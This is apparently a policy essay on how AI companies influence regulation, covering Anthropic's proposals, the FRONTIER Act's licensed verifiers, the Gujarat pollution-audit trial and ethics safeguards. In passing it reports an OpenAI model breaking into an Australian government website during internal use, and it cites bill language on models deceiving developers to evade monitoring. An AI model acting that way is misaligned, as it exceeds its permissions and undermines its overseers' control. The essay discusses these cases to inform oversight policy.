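Amodei answers, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that "passing laws can take time" and that companies should set voluntary standards together "in parallel with the regulatory route". This is a reasonable argument when the technology changes monthly and Congress is divided. His case is also helped by the fact that the Authority's founders first asked for federal oversight and went ahead alone only after the executive order stalled. A company that only wanted to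 avoid regulation would probably not have asked for a federal supervisor, unless it expected the supervisor to be weak.

There is little evidence so far that voluntary schemes have stopped a particular law. The White House killed the Utah bill seven months before the Accord. The FRONTIER Act was already before the House and remained there after the signing. Voluntary schemes may still have discouraged legislators from proposing bills they would otherwise have written.

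### Anthropic's proposals for binding law

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists what they would involve:

- companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally
- independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones
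- independent evaluators would work inside each company
- a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one
- companies would have to meet safety thresholds before they advanced their models further

This goes much further than the Accord, mainly because it would let the government stop a release. It would also apply inside the company, which is where OpenAI's model was when it broke into the Australian website. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi says Amodei presents the principles as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws.

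The proposals attracted few allies. Terry (2026), writing in a conservative magazine in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, called their reception outside Anthropic "chilly". Some safety experts thought they would fail to prevent the most dangerous advances. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, answered that "laws are better" than blog posts and promoted a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI, which he is sponsoring with Senator Bernie Sanders. Zvi finds even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate.

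Safety campaigners have also accused Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation" and weakening its own safety commitments. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had sponsored SB 1047, led a statement to that effect the day before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, and more than 1,000 people signed it. The Center adds that Anthropic's leaders are roughly the only funders of AI safety work, which discourages criticism. That is overstated, since other philanthropists pay for a good deal of it. But if a company pays for much of the campaigning for the rules it wants, as when Yandle's bootleggers fund the Baptists, the campaigners' agreement with the company is weaker evidence that it is right.

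### Telling sincere support from self-interest

A company can believe in a rule and also profit from it, so evidence of profit does not prove insincerity. Actions that a company would take only if it cared about the rule's purpose, or only if it did not, are more useful evidence.

Suppose company A is 100 days ahead of company B, and a law makes both wait 75 days before using a new model to build the next one. A keeps its 100-day lead. If A waits 75 days on its own, its lead could fall to as little as 25 days, though it would lose less if it kept working with its older models. A leader therefore risks little of its lead by supporting a common limit, but may lose much of it by acting alone. Anthropic has taken some steps alone. It delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, and it says it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.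 That wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days it suggested for everyone. The difference is consistent with a company that fears losing ground by acting alone, and also with one that mainly wants to limit its rivals.

Outsiders cannot easily check how much the six-week delay set Anthropic back, because they do not know when the run would otherwise have started. Embedded evaluators could check, if Anthropic let them publish what they learned. The warning in the company's share prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks" is less informative, because securities law gives companies a strong reason to disclose any risk that could lead investors to sue.

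Companies that are behind would benefit least from freezing the current order, so their support is better evidence than the leader's. The endorsements from Altman, Musk and Hassabis are therefore meaningful, but they were only statements, and each man could expect the government or antitrust law to stop a real agreement.

The drafting requests that companies make in private would be better evidence of what they want than anything they publish. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 is useful because it contains requests of this kind and is public. The company asked for weaker enforcement in cases where no harm had yet occurred and then supported the resulting bill, which is hard to explain if it wanted either no law or the strictest one.

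Gomez's accusation will look much weaker if the Authority, like FINRA, gives smaller firms a place on its board and lets an outside body hear appeals. It will look stronger if the Authority's founders hold every seat and choose the auditors who examine them, whatever the founders believe about safety.

In 2027, Congress could provide the clearest test of why companies signed the Accord. The FRONTIER Act would make independent audits compulsory, and the Accord's six signatories have already promised to hire auditors. A company that keeps that promise has little to lose from the bill, apart from its penalties for violations. If a signatory lobbies against the bill's audits on the grounds that the Accord makes them unnecessary, that will be good evidence that it signed to prevent such a law.

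## Safeguards against undue influence, and the evidence for them

The outside auditors in the White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act will tell the government little if they lose business whenever they report bad news. The best evidence on this problem and how to fix it comes from a trial of pollution audits in western India.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit, in most cases from a certified private firm. The plants chose and paid their auditors. A plant could get a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. This happened under rules that looked strict: auditing teams needed particular degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant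 for more than three years in a row, and the state's pollution regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They randomly placed about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under a new system with four changes:

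1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying 24,000 on average.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

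Under the old system, 29 percent of the readings the researchers checked falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to file a false reading of this kind, which lowers the share to about 6 percent. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from picking more honest firms.

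About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at all the plants they could reach. Emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own network, puts the fall at 28 percent. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and chance could explain the small drop in air pollution. The worst polluters made nearly all the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

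Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so the trial cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise that step. They also argue that the changes depend on one another, because a higher fee without checks would leave room for bribes, and auditors who were checked but not randomly assigned would still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency.

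In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors to plants at random across the state, according to J-PAL. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed fee. So a company can still pay for its own audit, as long as it cannot choose the auditor or bargain over the price.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Pollution has legal limits and standard instruments, so a second engineer can repeat a reading, but two competent testers could disagree about whether an AI model would help someone make a weapon. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of auditors, while only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each new auditor would need months to understand one of them. Fixed fees and repeat checks should carry over to AI more easily than frequent random assignment.

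### Licensed verifiers for AI

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic have a different plan for private oversight, which they first published in 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from government-licensed private regulators. The government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the private regulators would compete to find the cheapest way to achieve it. These regulators could write rules, monitor companies with their own software and impose fines.

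Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, and that industry bodies with that skill lack the public authority to decide how much risk or unfairness is acceptable. They propose that elected governments make these value judgements and private regulators choose the methods for meeting them.

Companies would choose and pay their own regulators and be free to switch, much as Gujarat's plants did before the trial. Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because a regulator that failed to achieve the government's result would lose its licence. That works if the government can measure the result. It can count car accidents and trace them to a particular regulator's clients. But in their example of testing whether a model could help terrorists make biological weapons, a panel of experts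 would have to judge whether a testing company's methods justify "high confidence". A lenient tester might keep its licence for years before anything went wrong. Gujarat could also revoke certificates, but without repeat checks it seldom knew whose to revoke. Anthropic would presumably be a customer in such a market, so Clark has an interest in how the market is designed.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create similar bodies called independent verification organisations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them. Any frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to retain one. The verifier would assess whether the developer's safety plan and practices keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, including risk from models the company uses only internally.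 It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

Parts of the bill would give verifiers better incentives than Gujarat's old auditors had. A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding. It could lose its licence if a model it had assessed proved unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This would give it a reason to report problems. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. Defying a suspension order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

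| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the trial | The plant | The plant, at a price it negotiates | The regulator, seldom in practice |
| Gujarat trial | The researchers, at random | A central pool, at a fixed rate | Independent engineers, on a random fifth of readings |
| Hadfield and Clark | The company, which can switch | The company, at a market price | The government, by measuring results |
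| FRONTIER Act verifiers | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer, with no rule on fees | The Under Secretary |
| White House Accord | The company | The company | Nobody |

But the developer would still choose its verifier, and the bill has no rule on verifiers' fees. It does restrict fees for a separate yearly audit of whether a large developer had followed its own safety plan. The auditor and the developer could not hold a financial interest in each other, and payment could not depend on the findings. These rules would stop a developer from paying extra for a good report, but not from hiring a different auditor the next year. Few developers would be big enough to need a verifier, so losing one client could greatly reduce a verifier's income. A verifier with three clients paying equal fees would lose a third of its income if one left.

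The bill defines acceptable risk as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This lets private verifiers largely decide how many deaths a useful product is worth risking, a decision Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make. The bill also shields verifiers from lawsuits unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. This protection should persuade more firms to become verifiers, but it removes another reason for them to be careful.

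Supporters like the idea of competing verifiers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute, so that methods can change as models do. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, wants a competitive market in which verifiers are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could well improve their methods, but in Gujarat it also rewarded the most lenient auditors. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that some companies objected to the audits themselves in an earlier draft.

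Congress could fix the main weakness with a short amendment under which the Under Secretary would assign verifiers and developers would pay fixed fees into a pool. The bill already lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. Using that power regularly and without notice would come close to Gujarat's repeat checks. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether verifiers are really independent.

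None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues found their plans for AI still unclear in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Some states are acting on their own. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study, due by 1 November 2026, of whether the state should license verifiers.

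### Publishing meetings and drafts

Disclosure rules target influence exerted in private. The simplest version requires officials to publish whom they met and what about, as senior European Commission staff now do. A stronger version also requires them to publish any text a company supplied, so outsiders can compare it with the final rule. Without such a rule, outsiders had to rely on campaign groups to obtain Google's and Microsoft's papers on the EU's code of practice.

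There is little evidence that disclosure reduces influence. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules would be enough, and one thought publishing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. Another disagreed, citing the Lobbying Disclosure Act as a transparency law that works. The White House office that reviews federal rules has had to publish records of its meetings with outsiders since 1993. Lobbying there continued, and the records helped Haeder and Yackee study it.

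Having to keep a log of contacts also burdens small groups more than large ones. If the log takes 60 hours a year, it uses 1.5 percent of the working time of a two-person charity and 0.03 percent of that of a 100-person policy department. Governments can avoid most of this problem by making officials keep the log, as the EU does with its minutes. The FRONTIER Act would use the ordinary American procedure of publishing a draft rule and inviting comments, which does not require officials to disclose the meetings they held before the draft.

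### Balanced committees and a paid opponent

Officials who hear mostly from companies may adopt the companies' view of a problem before they draft any rules. Balanced advisory committees are meant to prevent this. In the United States, a 1972 law requires federal advisory committees to include a fair balance of views and, in most cases, to meet in public. The EU's AI Act requires a balanced advisory forum and a separate panel of scientists who are independent of AI providers.

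The theoretical case for balanced advisory committees is stronger than the evidence for them. Krishna and Morgan's model supports consulting advisers with opposite biases, but it assumes that all the advisers know the facts, and a consumer group with one seat and no engineers doesn't know them. Committees also work slowly, and officials can bypass them by consulting companies individually.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a safeguard they called tripartism. A public-interest group would join the regulator and the company as a third party. It would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the two, and have the same power as the regulator to take the company to court. Companies and regulators could still cooperate, which often makes rules work better, but they could no longer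 make a quiet deal that harmed the public. Companies might try to win over the group as well, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place.

American utility regulation already provides funding for groups that can challenge the industry's claims. Many states pay for an office that represents customers when electricity companies ask to raise prices, and California makes utilities cover the costs of outside groups whose contribution helped to shape a decision. This suits price cases because both sides argue over the same accounts. A similar group for frontier AI would need a good deal of money, staff who understand the models, and security checks, since it might see details that would help an attacker.

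Neither the EU's code of practice nor the FRONTIER Act funds such a party. Wei and colleagues recommend giving groups outside industry more access, especially at what one interviewee called "the very early stage", before a draft exists. They acknowledge that wider consultation could delay rules while the technology moves quickly.

### Conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods

Conflict-of-interest rules limit what officials and advisers may own, while cooling-off rules limit where former officials may work or whom they may lobby. Former US senators, for example, may not lobby Congress for two years after leaving office. These rules target influence through contacts and future jobs. The studies of lobbyists' revenue and patent examiners are fairly good evidence that the problem exists, but not that cooling-off periods solve it.

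Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave two examples from AI policy. Cédric O, a former French minister once known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the AI Act that would have helped the company. A top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer joined Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at the senator's first AI forum. Microsoft might have had two seats anyway, because it is one of the largest companies in the field.

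The main drawback of strict rules on later employment is that they deter recruits. The British testing institute relies on people who came from AI companies, and some of them would not have joined if the rules had kept them from going back. Wei and colleagues want stronger rules but say that governments must balance them against the need for experts. A narrower rule would deter fewer recruits if it let a tester join any company except one whose model she had evaluated in the past year. Government ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to judge which jobs create a conflict, according to one interviewee, so they may need training more than new rules.

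Stock ownership is a particular problem in AI because many experts own shares in the companies they would have to examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that an audit's lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company and that everyone else who takes part disclose theirs. This allows some conflicts of interest so that more people can serve as auditors. It would not have helped much in Gujarat, where the auditors' conflict came from their fees.

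### Public money for staff and research

A government with its own engineers depends less on what companies tell it. The British testing institute's record supports spending on such expertise, although nobody knows how many of the weaknesses it found developers would have found without it. Wei and colleagues recommend fully funding NIST and giving independent funding to universities, think tanks and private auditors. Academics also need independent access to computing power, since those who borrow it from companies may end up studying what the companies find useful.

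The cost is small compared with what the developers spend on training. Britain's £66 million a year is less than 1 percent of the $10 billion in AI spending over three years that would subject a company to the FRONTIER Act's strictest rules.

Public experts have interests too. An agency that tests for danger gets a larger budget when people worry about danger, and its staff may be thinking about their next job. A government may also want good results from its own country's companies. An agency's source of funding matters as well. Since 1992, fees from drug companies have paid for much of the FDA's work on new medicines, and the agency negotiates its review-time targets with the industry before Congress renews the fees. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a registration fee but would not charge them for the government's own testing.

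### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Companies can also influence regulators by staying silent, as Boeing did about its simulator test. A duty to report takes away their legal excuse for silence. Officials who hear nothing then know that the company either found nothing or broke the law.

The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. These include loss of control of a model and, in some cases, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Developers would also have to send summaries of the risks from internal use about every three months. Under the 72-hour rule, OpenAI might have reported the Australian breach within days of discovering it instead of weeks later. But the report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, and only if officials agreed that a model moving through a government website counted as loss of control. The rule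 would not have made OpenAI notice the breach any sooner.

Reporting rules also depend on someone inside the company being willing to say that an incident happened. Whistleblower laws protect employees who do so from dismissal or other punishment. The evidence for these laws in this field comes mostly from single cases. At Boeing, for example, legal protection might have persuaded some authorised representatives to tell the FAA what they knew about MCAS. Protection can also lead to mistaken or malicious reports, and an employee might reveal information that is itself dangerous, so most whistleblower laws direct people to report to a particular official.

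California's SB 53 gives whistleblower protections to employees who work on catastrophic risk and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's AI Act extends the Union's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. In the United States Congress, a June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), included whistleblower protections, but none of the nine sections of the FRONTIER Act, introduced a month later, is about them. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but it would not give employees new protection from being fired for doing so.

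### Managing industry or keeping it out

Wei and colleagues accept that companies will take part in making AI rules, and seek to balance company influence with better-informed officials, more access for others and stronger ethics rules. Birhane and colleagues instead draw on campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries to call for a separation of public and private interests and binding rules on how governments deal with companies. They also want journalists, trade unions, lawsuits and independent audits to put outside pressure on regulators.

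Both groups favour independent oversight and rules on conflicts of interest, but they disagree on whether contact with industry is a normal part of making rules or whether governments should keep it to a minimum. Tobacco control has the strictest version of the second approach. Guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty say governments should deal with the industry only when necessary to regulate it, and should do so openly.

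That approach suits tobacco because the industry's interests conflict directly with public health and doctors outside it know what smoking does. AI companies, however, hold much of the evidence about frontier AI. Officials who refused to meet developers would probably have written worse rules on training thresholds and on models that companies use only internally. It makes more sense to keep companies out of decisions than to stop them from providing facts. Engineers from OpenAI or Google could explain to officials how a test works and what it costs, then leave before the officials decide how much risk to allow. A company's technical advice can still steer that decision, but officials with their own experts would be more likely to notice.

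None of these safeguards deals well with the cultural influence that Kwak described. Many of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed thought targeted rules could do little about it. Officials who come from varied backgrounds or know about this influence might be less susceptible to it, but nobody has tested either idea in AI policy.

### A checklist for one association

Officials and journalists can use these questions to judge how far to rely on a trade association's advice. The answers are about the Frontier Model Forum.

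| Question | The Forum's record |
|---|---|
| Can outsiders read what it asks officials for? | Mostly. Its briefs, comments and testimony are public, but nobody outside can confirm that it makes no private requests. |
| Who decides its positions? | Six companies, with one director each. |
| Do people with other interests take part before it publishes? | Sometimes. Outside biosafety experts joined its working groups, but they have no vote on the board. |
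| Can others test its claims? | Partly. Its methods are public, but many of its members' test results are not. |
| Does its advice ever cost its members anything? | Perhaps. Its work on biological risk calls for safeguards, but mostly ones its members already accept. |
| Does it check on its members? | There is no public sign that it inspects them. |
| Can officials judge its advice without its help? | More easily in Britain than in the United States. |

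The Forum does best on openness. An official can reasonably rely on its briefs to explain how a jailbreak works or how developers count training compute, since other experts can read them and object. Its advice on what companies should have to disclose, or on when a model needs stronger safeguards, deserves more suspicion, because its members would be subject to the resulting rules and nobody else had a vote on the advice.

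Two changes would improve its record without much burden. It could publish a list of its staff's contacts with officials, so outsiders could check its claim that it does not lobby. It could also give some board seats to people with no stake in the member companies, as FINRA does, and let those directors publish a dissent when they disagree with a brief.
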